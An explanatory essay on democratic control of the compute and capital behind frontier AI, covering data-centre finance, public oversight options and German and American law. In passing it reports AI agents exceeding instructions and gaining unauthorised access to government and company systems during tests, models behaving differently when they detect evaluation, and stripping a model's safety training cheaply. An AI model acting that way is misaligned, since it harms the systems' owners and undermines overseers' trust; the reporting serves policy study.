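# Democratic control of the computing power and capital behind frontier AI

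## What does frontier AI development need, and what would democratic control of it mean?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies develop most of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. These companies need skilled staff and data, but almost nobody else can match their compute (the processing power used to train and run models) or the capital that pays for it. Democratic control of those resources would give legislatures, courts, local communities and the wider public a real say in who builds computing capacity, on what terms and for whose use.

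### What a training run is

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. They start out random, so the model is useless at first. In a training run, computers feed the model a batch of text, have it predict what comes next, measure the error, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce it. They repeat this with new batches through trillions of words. Developers usually then train the model further on tasks whose results they can check, such as writing code that has to run.

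The arithmetic is simple, but there is an enormous amount of it, and companies do it on accelerators, chips specialised for AI calculations. The research institute Epoch AI, which estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia accelerator from 2022. An H100 can do about two thousand trillion simple operations a second. At that full theoretical speed, a single H100 would need some 16,000 years for a training run of 10²⁷ operations, a round number chosen for illustration. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) describes a site in Indiana where Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them, with the equivalent of 818,000 H100s. At the same theoretical speed, that site would finish the run in about a week. In practice it would take longer, because accelerators are idle part of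 the time until data arrives or other accelerators finish their work.

So many accelerators sit on one campus because a slow connection between them keeps them all waiting. Each works on its own share of the batch or slice of the model, but they have to exchange results constantly. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft is repurposing Foxconn's failed Wisconsin venture*, Microsoft's engineers designed their Fairwater site in Wisconsin to run as one supercomputer. Bigger sites make it easier to train more capable models, and Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

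Operators can divide a large data centre among many jobs and customers, as Epoch AI notes in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and some of the capacity goes to running finished models for users. An official who approves a data centre therefore does not learn from the approval whether it will be used for a large training run or for other work.

### Why companies commit the money years ahead

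Workers began clearing land at New Carlisle in February 2024. Seven buildings were running by June 2025, at an estimated cost of $15.1 billion. Eleven more were running by October 2026, and Epoch AI expects another fourteen in early 2028.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a major operator typically needs 24 months to get from project approval to running chips in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany, excluding the initial land permits and planning. The chips are the most expensive part and usually arrive last, so a developer does not pay for everything at the start. But developers who borrow often have to secure the funds in advance, and interest builds up while the site earns nothing. In the paper's model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5%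 of its lifetime value, which is more than it would lose if the price of electricity doubled.

Scarcity also pushes Anthropic to sign compute contracts early. The company told investors that compute on short-term terms "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, and that those purchases were the main reason for its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus includes contracts for capacity that starts as late as 2031, and others that last up to 20 years. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), a review of research on market power and rights, argues that fixed costs on this scale favour firms that can finance large projects internally or reserve capacity years ahead.

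### How much money, and whose

In late November 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known AI data centre, with 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The table compares four large sites, using figures from the New Carlisle page and from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), *AI data centers updates* (2026) and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026). These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

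| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | Power and cost at latest full estimate | Planned power and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI | 946 MW, $35.8bn (August 2026) | 1,531 MW, $58.0bn (early 2027) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW, $39.3bn (October 2026) | 1,925 MW, $72.9bn (early 2028) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW, $31.2bn (November 2026) | Already at planned size |
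| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 369 MW, $14.0bn (July 2026) | 2,263 MW, $85.7bn (mid-2028) |

The second and third columns matter for any attempt at control because the company that trains a model often does not own the machines it uses. A law that binds only AI developers can therefore fail to cover the owner of the chips, and a planning condition on the owner may not bind the developer.

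Most of the money comes from a few very large companies. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025 on capital expenditures (lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power supply). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tallied their expected spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion as of the end of October. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses a narrower measure and reports that investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking was 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share.

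Promises for later years are larger still. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, relays a Bloomberg count of future commitments at those four companies and Oracle, which includes some leases of 30 years and some spending unrelated to data centres. Anthropic alone had committed to about $895.4 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure, according to the securities filing that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, described for Fortune. (Adding that to Bloomberg's total would count some buildings twice, since Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google.)

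Of the $895 billion, $213.8 billion comes with conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a later amendment put the total at $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045 and $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, it would take in $68 billion a year, which would not quite cover the coming year's payments, even before salaries, although the company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

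Government programmes are smaller and slower. In June 2025, the month OpenAI's Abilene site received its first chips, the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its AI gigafactories, very large computing sites that the European Union and its member states would part-fund. By December, Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues published their paper in June 2026, the Commission had delayed its formal call for proposals and nobody had started building a gigafactory. They estimated that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to hold less compute than New Carlisle.

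The United States also has a public programme, the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing. *Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, lists it with Canadian, Indian and European schemes, and advises governments not to try to copy commercial spending. On these figures, few could afford to. If the public is to have a say over most frontier compute, it will need some means other than buying the machines.

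### How a state becomes involved

There are six such routes, counting payment, and many projects combine several.

- The state funds: the European Union and its member states plan to pay part of the cost of gigafactories. Tax relief is a less visible form of funding, worth about $338 million over the life of a 100-megawatt American site in the Carnegie model.
- The state owns: the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity utility, supplies Colossus 2. Elon Musk announced a new link of almost a gigawatt in November 2026, though the utility had confirmed no such figure, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).
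- The state buys: public hospitals and schools pay for AI services that run on commercial compute.
- The state guarantees: a treasury promises a bank that it will repay a data-centre loan if the borrower defaults.
- The state permits: officials in Cochise County, Arizona, scheduled a vote for December 9, 2026 on a SpaceX campus of up to 6 gigawatts, and the state's attorney general asked them to delay it, as Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) records.
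- The state regulates: Ohio introduced special electricity tariffs for data centres, so that these large users carry more of the risk of new grid investment.

A legislature's usual tool is budget control, the power to grant, refuse or attach conditions to public spending. It works best where the state is a funder, owner or buyer. It works poorly for guarantees, which are contingent liabilities. They cost the treasury nothing unless the borrower fails to repay, so a government can issue one even in a year when it has no money to spend. Marciniak warns that guarantees and tax concessions can leave households with the losses while the owners keep the gains. Most of the $720–740 billion never enters a public budget, so public control of it relies mainly on permits and regulation.

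### Four questions about control

*Public AI* defines public control as "mechanisms for collective decision-making and accountability", which it takes to imply public oversight, funding or production. This is a reasonable start, but it is loose. A government could claim to meet the definition by paying for a computing centre that a company runs as it likes, or by having the power to shut down a site while owning none. Four narrower questions distinguish these two cases.

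A parliament, a minister, a county board or only the directors of a company might authorise the decision, and their claims to speak for the public differ a great deal. Companies also have some choice of whom to ask. The developer of Colossus 2 put its gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests it may have done so to get quicker approval.

Outsiders know the size of most of these sites because somebody counted cooling units in satellite photographs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says the sites' true capacity and progress had "remained opaque" until Epoch's staff began to compile such evidence. Anthropic's commitments became public because the company wanted to sell shares, and American law requires companies that do so to tell investors about their obligations. Those disclosures cover prices and dates, and were never meant to inform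 legislatures about what the compute is for.

Democratic control depends partly on who can change or stop a project. Anthropic negotiated termination rights for part of its spending. A town next to a data centre has no such right because it is not a party to the contract. It depends on public bodies being able to refuse a permit, attach a condition, withhold a subsidy or get a court order. These powers are less useful if nobody can afford to use them, and stopping a project costs more with every building that opens.

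Accountability covers both who pays if something goes wrong and who has to explain themselves, with something to lose if the explanation is poor. Marciniak uses the term "private governance" for cases in which a firm's contracts and technical choices set conditions for people who cannot negotiate them. He argues that the danger is greatest when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, the decisions are opaque and there is no effective review. His article is a narrative review, so it offers a way to sort cases but does not measure how common they are. Public officials are not always held accountable either, because most of the politicians who approve a 20-year contract will have left office before it ends.

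### Before the commitment or after it

The timing of a decision affects all four answers. A legislature or the public can decide on a commitment before anyone makes it (prior approval), or committees, auditors or courts can examine the decision afterwards (later scrutiny).

In January 2024 the New Carlisle site was still farmland, and a public body could have rejected the plan to build there at little cost. But it could not have known which models the site would train. An inquiry that opened eighteen months later would have had far better evidence, but by then seven buildings were running and $15 billion had been invested in them. At that stage a court can still annul an unlawful permit, while a committee can usually only recommend conditions or better rules for future projects.

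The main argument against prior approval is that it takes time. In the Carnegie model, the United States ranks second of ten countries for data-centre returns, and a one-year delay drops it to fifth. A democracy that spends a year deliberating may lose the project to a country that approves it without deliberation. The Carnegie analysis presents its conclusions as tentative, since the model describes a hypothetical site and rests on contestable assumptions. The model also leaves out whatever the deliberation might have protected.

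If saving a year is worth $550 million to the owner of a 100-megawatt site, as they estimate, a government that can decide quickly also has something valuable to trade. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose offering faster review to projects that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments. A legislature could set those terms in advance and leave officials to apply them, so projects would still need prior approval but not a separate vote on every site.

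Companies also build in stages, and each stage can need new permission. An air-quality permit filing covered the next fourteen buildings at New Carlisle in May 2026, almost two years before Epoch AI expects them to run. Regulators could still use what they learned from the first eighteen buildings to shape the terms for the rest, unless someone had already promised the company its permit.

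## Does concentrating compute and capital make democratic control harder or easier?

The few companies that can afford frontier training runs decide how fast frontier AI advances. Two of them slowed down in autumn 2026. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

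In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a training run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, giving two main reasons. The company wanted better alignment, so that the model behaves more reliably as intended, and better security for its weights, the parameters that a thief could copy. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work.

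No legislature, court or regulator ordered either pause. OpenAI set its own test for restarting, and Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on the last day of the month in which pretraining was due to begin. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had already paused frontier training once that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that such slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions".

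Concentration helped in one respect, since two management teams could slow a large part of frontier development without persuading hundreds of others, but it also left the decision to those two teams.

### The case that it makes control harder

The argument has four premises:

- Companies that build on this scale can play governments against each other.
- Their commitments outlast parliaments.
- The people who understand the systems work for the companies.
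- Outside researchers cannot check the companies' claims without comparable compute.

The bargaining premise is strongest before construction starts. Marciniak points out that a few buyers can be large enough to affect how a region plans its electricity system and still be free to go elsewhere. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group critical of the industry, says companies demand tax incentives before they agree to build, costing American states and localities billions of dollars. But a company cannot move a finished data centre, and some places have refused to compete. The institute credits local campaigns with pausing construction in the Netherlands and Chile. Much of the bidding probably takes place within the United States, which has about 75% of the world's AI compute according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026). A national limit on tax breaks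 could therefore stop a good deal of it.

Anthropic's payment commitments run to 2045. By the end of that year Britain must hold at least four general elections, and American voters will have elected the House of Representatives nine more times. A private contract does not prevent any of those legislatures from changing the law, but lenders, suppliers and electricity companies will have invested on the assumption that the law stays the same, and they will all lobby against a change. The pauses of 2026 suggest that restricting how a site is used costs less than closing it, because a company that stops a training run can use the same chips to serve customers. Such a rule may still be affordable when closing the site no longer is.

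The premise about expertise is harder to answer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that oversight rests on the assumption that overseers can evaluate what they oversee, and that frontier AI weakens this assumption because recent models can detect tests and behave differently in them. Even insiders struggle to evaluate these systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from agents in internal tests in May 2026, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A parliamentary committee with a few advisers would probably not have understood it sooner.

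Government agencies can also have the expertise to oversee AI. America's Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and Rost rates its accountability as strong because it reviews evidence before sale and can order recalls afterwards. Most of those devices do one narrow task that the agency's reviewers can still assess. Rost compared only six arrangements and was the only person who scored them. A legislature could improve poorly designed institutions, but he acknowledges that he cannot tell whether oversight of frontier AI is weak because of their design or because of how capable the models are.

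Marciniak describes the compute gap between companies and public-interest researchers as a threat to scientific freedom. A university group can study small models but may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about a frontier model. Some groups accept free cloud computing from the companies, and this may steer them towards topics that suit those companies.

Some checks on AI models need a lot of compute, while others mostly need permission. Repeating a training run takes a site like New Carlisle. Running a single copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). After OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations'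 systems. No outsider could have done that search without Anthropic's consent. Outsiders do sometimes find incidents without such access. The evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website, though OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote. Public computing centres might narrow the compute gap, and a legal right of access to models and records would help even if the state bought no chips.

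### Do some technologies need central authority?

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued more generally, in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, that some technologies require particular forms of authority, or at least fit some forms better than others. His clearest example was the atomic bomb, which is so lethal that it needs a strict chain of command. He contrasted it with solar power, which many of its supporters thought better suited to local control. He also asked whether the authority needed to run a technical system has to spread into the politics around it.

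Applied to frontier AI, the argument would have three steps. First, the accelerators in a training run have to work as one system. Second, somebody has to schedule, secure and repair that system, and cannot put each repair to a vote. Third, the operator treats outside interference as a danger to the work, and governments that want the work done come to agree. The first two steps are sound for today's methods, but the third does not follow from them, because the authority to run a site is separate from the authority to decide what it is for. At New Carlisle, for example, one company already owns the chips and another uses them.

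Sastry and colleagues note that nuclear weapons have locks that require more than one authorised person, and they discuss a similar mechanism for AI, which they call speculative. Chips would start a very large run only after several parties, such as a regulator and an independent auditor, had approved it with cryptographic signatures. This would split authority, but it would be democratic only if some of the signatories answered to the public.

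Another reply draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who documented irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that their users had governed for generations without a private owner or a central state in charge. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) extends her work to AI and argues for several overlapping centres of authority. Ostrom's cases show that a large shared resource can survive without a single ruler, but they are an imperfect guide to frontier compute. It is hard to keep people out of a fishery, so its users have a strong reason to agree on rules. The owner of a data centre can easily keep people out, and those affected would have to raise billions of dollars to build their own. Garrido-Merchán lists the compute bottleneck among the limits of the approach.

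Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, think philosophers have focused too much on individual artefacts and their immediate social effects. Their criticism applies here because little about AI chips themselves requires unaccountable rule. The pressure towards it comes more from the contracts, debts and international rivalry surrounding the chips.

### The case that it makes control easier

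Data and algorithms are hard for governments to regulate because anyone can copy them. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute governable.

Large computing sites are detectable. Epoch AI estimates them from outside using their buildings, cooling units and permits, and a state can use the same evidence to list the sites and work out who is able to train a frontier model. Larger sites have made this easier since Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024, when AI supercomputers drew only up to dozens of megawatts. To learn what a site is doing, a state would need reports from the owner, which could expose the private business of other customers.

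Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user. A chip that is busy with one job also cannot do another. The American government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict RSA, a published encryption algorithm. But a state can block chip exports, reserve capacity for chosen users, or make cloud companies demand a safety audit before they rent out compute on a large scale.

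An inspector can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up their speed, so a law can set a threshold that exempts small users. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Renting that much computing power cost at least $100 million at the time, so the rule could apply only to large companies. The Trump administration later rescinded the order.

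Finally, very few firms supply advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of accelerator. A government with power over one of these firms, as the United States has, can therefore affect the whole industry. Most legislatures, including Australia's Parliament, have no comparable firm to regulate, so for them this concentration is a reason to worry about decisions made elsewhere.

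All this applies mainly to the frontier. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given level of ability, even as the newest models use more of it. A control that catches the first company to build a dangerous model may therefore miss later ones. It also doesn't stop people from altering a model after its release. Researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with one chip and $200. Training methods that work across many scattered sites would also make detection harder.

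### Who uses the controls

None of the four properties makes whoever uses them accountable to anyone. An elected government could use a register of large computing sites to enforce a safety law, but an authoritarian one could use it to find computing it does not control. A regulator can cut off a reckless developer's access to computing, and a company can do the same to a critic. Marciniak notes that terms of service can already define what research a provider permits and when it may suspend an account. OpenAI and Anthropic were able to pause their own training because they controlled access to the machines.

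Sastry and colleagues accept this objection. They call compute governance "a double-edged sword" that could help to infringe civil liberties and "prop up the powerful", and they warn that corporations may capture the regulator. Several of them, including the lead author, worked at OpenAI. They also count decision-makers at AI companies among the "policymakers" who might use these tools. Their safeguards include leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing the controls periodically and attaching procedural protections to every control. Those protections work only if somebody outside the controlling body enforces them.

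The four properties show only that compute is easy to control. The argument that concentration makes democratic control easier must therefore also assume that whoever controls the compute answers to the public.

### Dispersing capacity or making its owners answer

One remedy is to spread capacity more widely. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, discusses open-weight models (which anyone can download), computing on local devices, public computing cooperatives, and national or regional systems. Lovén argues that each moves the risk of capture somewhere else. In a cooperative, power passes from investors to whoever writes the rules for sharing the machines. A national system may come to depend on a favoured supplier.

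He also thinks that a partial remedy can be worse than none. If a model's weights are open but the public has no compute, only those who own accelerators can audit it properly. If a public centre offers access only to closed models, its managers become new gatekeepers. His opinion article does not measure how often these failures happen, but the mechanisms are plausible.

Dispersing compute also has drawbacks. Ten sites with a tenth of New Carlisle's capacity each could not easily do the same training run, and ten full-sized copies would cost around $390 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate for the present site. More sites would be harder to monitor, and nobody can recall open weights once released. But a refusal by one supplier would matter less, and more people could test the companies' claims.

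The other remedy leaves the large sites in place and makes their owners answer to public bodies. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* proposes licences for training runs above a compute threshold, risk assessments as a condition of access to frontier compute, and a regulator with the power to pause a model's release. The article concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in widely used software. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release it broadly. No regulator had the authority to require that decision or to block a release. The European Union's enforcement powers over such models began in August, but its rules are vague about how much a company must reduce the risk.

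Just Security presents the power to pause releases as friendly to innovation because regulators would not interfere in training or testing. But this is also a weakness, because harm can occur before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into other systems between May and July 2026 were in internal training and evaluations, so a regulator who waited for the release would have acted too late to prevent the break-ins. Sastry and colleagues similarly argue that states have to regulate development as well as release.

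Doing so requires skilled inspectors and protection for the trade secrets the state collects. Everyone with a veto can block useful work as well as reckless work, and the companies keep their wealth and bargaining power while they help to shape the rules. Amodei wants legislation too. His proposals, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include outside audits, evaluators with access like an employee's, and a speed limit on AI systems that build better AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that independent evaluators can currently inspect and warn but cannot stop anything, and employee-like access alone would not change that. Political will is also a problem. After OpenAI's September pause, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

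For training frontier models, holding the owners accountable looks like a better use of public money than spreading compute more widely, since few governments could pay to spread it enough. Spreading compute makes more sense for checking the models, which often needs far less of it and works best when the checkers are independent of the company. Some people would instead merge frontier work into a single national or international project, which would increase concentration and make it matter even more who oversees the project.

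### Access instead of ownership

Most governments can neither build a frontier site nor regulate the firms that do. The Tony Blair Institute counts only 32 countries with AI-specific data centres. It advises the rest, and most of the 32, to secure dependable access to frontier models and compute rather than try to own everything, while keeping enough domestic capacity for essential services such as health care and national security. In the institute's view, a country that relies on foreign platforms gets better models for less money than if it insisted on its own machines, but gives up some control. The institute recommends systems that work with more than one supplier, so that a government can switch, and warns that "sovereign" cloud services sold by foreign companies may give only the appearance of control.

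This is financially realistic, but access alone gives a parliament no say over the timing or safeguards of the next training run. Access can also come with conditions. The United Arab Emirates obtained American frontier compute by accepting export controls and limits on its collaboration with China. A democracy that signs a similar agreement is making foreign policy as well as buying a service. Its parliament could insist on seeing the conditions, the length of the contract and the cost of leaving before ministers sign.

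## Which decisions must a legislature make itself?

Ministers can sometimes sign a contract for compute without first getting parliament's permission. Germany, the United States and Britain all require legislative authority before a government spends public money or restricts what people may do. But they differ considerably in how specific that authority must be, and governments can make some large commitments without a separate vote.

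### Germany: the reactor at Kalkar

German courts hold that parliament must decide the essential matters in any field of law itself, above all where basic rights are at stake, rather than leave them to officials. The leading case on a new technology is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). It concerned a fast-breeder reactor, which is designed to produce more nuclear fuel, in the form of plutonium, than it burns.

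Under Germany's Atomic Energy Act of 1959, anyone who builds or runs a nuclear installation needs a licence. Applicants must take every precaution necessary in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. On December 18, 1972, the authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor near Kalkar, and the owner of a farm less than a mile away sued.

The farmer lost in the local court, but judges on the higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia thought that producing and recycling plutonium had such grave implications for public safety and citizens' rights that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for breeders. *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), an abstract, lists the principles at stake as the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law. The court asked the Constitutional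 Court whether the licensing section was constitutional if officials could use it to approve a fast breeder.

In August 1978 the Constitutional Court upheld the section. It agreed that only the legislature could decide whether Germany should have nuclear power, because the decision affects citizens' freedom and living conditions so deeply. But the legislature had already made that decision by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which the court read as covering fast breeders. Parliament did not have to declare separately that it accepted the risks of this type of reactor.

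The judges also held that not every important decision belongs to parliament. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, assigns some to other bodies. The chancellor, for example, has the power to set general policy. The court held that these bodies have democratic legitimacy even though voters do not elect them directly.

The court still had to address the vague wording, since "existing scientific knowledge" does not specify how thick a wall should be. It compared three ways to write a technical standard. If a law requires generally recognised technical rules, a judge only has to find out what most practitioners think, but the rules lag behind new technology. Requiring the state of the art keeps the law more current but makes compliance harder to check. Requiring existing scientific knowledge is the most demanding, because safety measures have to follow the research. The judges thought that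 rigid rules would make people less safe, and they called the open wording a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". For similar reasons, they let officials decide how much residual risk to accept, provided the permitted probability of an accident fell as the possible harm grew.

Nobody in 1978 knew whether breeder reactors would prove useful or harmful. The court held that no legal criteria existed for judging this, so judges who overruled the politicians would only be substituting their own guess. It left the decision to the legislature and the government, each within its own powers, because they bear the political responsibility. It added that the constitution may oblige the legislature to re-examine the original decision if unforeseen developments call it into question.

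The Bundestag, Germany's elected chamber, took up the subject within months. The record of its December 14 sitting, *125. Sitzung* (1978), lists a motion on the Kalkar reactor and another from the governing parties on a commission of inquiry. Builders finished the plant in 1985. By then the governing party in North Rhine-Westphalia wanted to leave nuclear power, and the operators never got permission to start the reactor, according to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project. The project had cost about 7 billion marks when it ended in March 1991. Politicians could stop Kalkar because the operators still needed another licence, but by then most of the money had been spent.

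A German government would need a statute before it could license frontier training runs. Judging by Kalkar, that statute could be quite general about safety, and officials could keep applying it to systems its drafters never imagined. The ruling is much less help to someone who wants to force a vote on frontier AI now, because the farmer was challenging a licence and a training run in Germany does not need one.

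### The Bundestag's budget

The Basic Law is stricter about money. The Bundestag passes the federal budget as a statute, and Article 115 requires a federal law for any guarantee that could lead to spending in later years. That law must state the amount or make it possible to calculate. Officials also need authorisation in the budget to sign a contract with payments in future years.

The Constitutional Court enforces these rules. In a 2011 case about loans to Greece and the euro rescue fund, it held that the Bundestag may not give away its overall responsibility for the budget through open-ended guarantees, and must approve each large international aid measure individually. The court has not extended this rule from other countries' debts to a guarantee for a company. In 2023 it struck down the transfer of €60 billion in unused pandemic borrowing to a climate fund, from which the government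 had also planned to subsidise chip factories.

### The United States: money and delegated power

Under the Appropriations Clause of the US Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only if Congress has appropriated it by law. The Antideficiency Act also forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated, unless another law allows it. But Congress can choose to give up its yearly vote on funding. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the permanent funding of a consumer-protection agency, ruling that an appropriation need only identify a source of money and a purpose.

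Congress can also delegate decisions. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has allowed this as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever uses the power. The Court has struck down statutes under this test only in 1935, and it upheld another broad delegation in 2025.

A newer limit concerns how courts read statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. American judges applying this rule ask whether Congress clearly meant to let an agency decide, whereas German judges ask whether parliament has decided the essential matter itself. An agency that claimed authority over frontier AI under an old statute would probably do worse in American courts than the Kalkar licensing authorities did in German ones.

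### Emergencies

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government, without waiting for Congress, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion set out what became the usual test of presidential power. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when he acts against its will. Where Congress has been silent, his power depends on the circumstances. Under this test, Truman's power was at its weakest, because five years earlier Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes.

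Later presidents learned to rely on a statute. One of the most useful is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Truman's lawyers admitted he had not followed. It lets the president make companies fill defence orders first, support production with loans, guarantees and purchases, and collect information from industry. Congress has defined "national defense" in the Act broadly enough to include energy production and critical infrastructure. President Biden's 2023 reporting rule for large training runs relied on the Act.

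The president often brings these powers into use by making a finding himself. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). In October he made a finding about shortfalls in energy production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). An earlier order had already let the Interior and Energy departments use some of the energy powers independently of each other (*Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments*, 2026). Congress did not vote on any of these steps.

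Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising industries they favour. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) offers recent evidence for this, reporting that the latest project to receive money was a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. But Congress provides the money and must periodically renew most of the Act. It could narrow the definition of national defence at the next renewal, though so far it has mostly widened it.

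### Can Washington displace state AI laws?

State legislatures have passed many of the American laws that bind AI developers. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption when federal rules leave no room for state ones or when a state law conflicts with them.

Federal preemption of state safety rules can still leave states free to act for other reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep a moratorium on new nuclear plants, even though the federal government had exclusive control over radiation safety. The state could refuse plants for economic reasons, and it argued that the lack of an approved way to dispose of nuclear waste made them a financial risk. Similarly, even if Congress took exclusive control of AI safety, a state might be able to refuse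 data centres because of their effect on electricity bills, unless Congress barred that too.

The present dispute began in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also directed officials to draft a preemption statute for Congress that spared state laws on compute and data-centre infrastructure, apart from "generally applicable permitting reforms". So even the administration's plan would leave states much of their power over the physical sites.

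An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department has to identify the law, the Justice Department has to sue, and a court has to grant an injunction. By late November 2026, this process had produced no court ruling in favor of the administration's preemption theory.

Litigation can still put pressure on a state. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act on April 9, 2026, alleging that the law violated free speech and three other constitutional rules (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The Justice Department joined two weeks later with an equal-protection argument (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*, 2026). On May 14, Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement. The lawsuit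 was probably not the only reason, since legislators had already postponed the original law.

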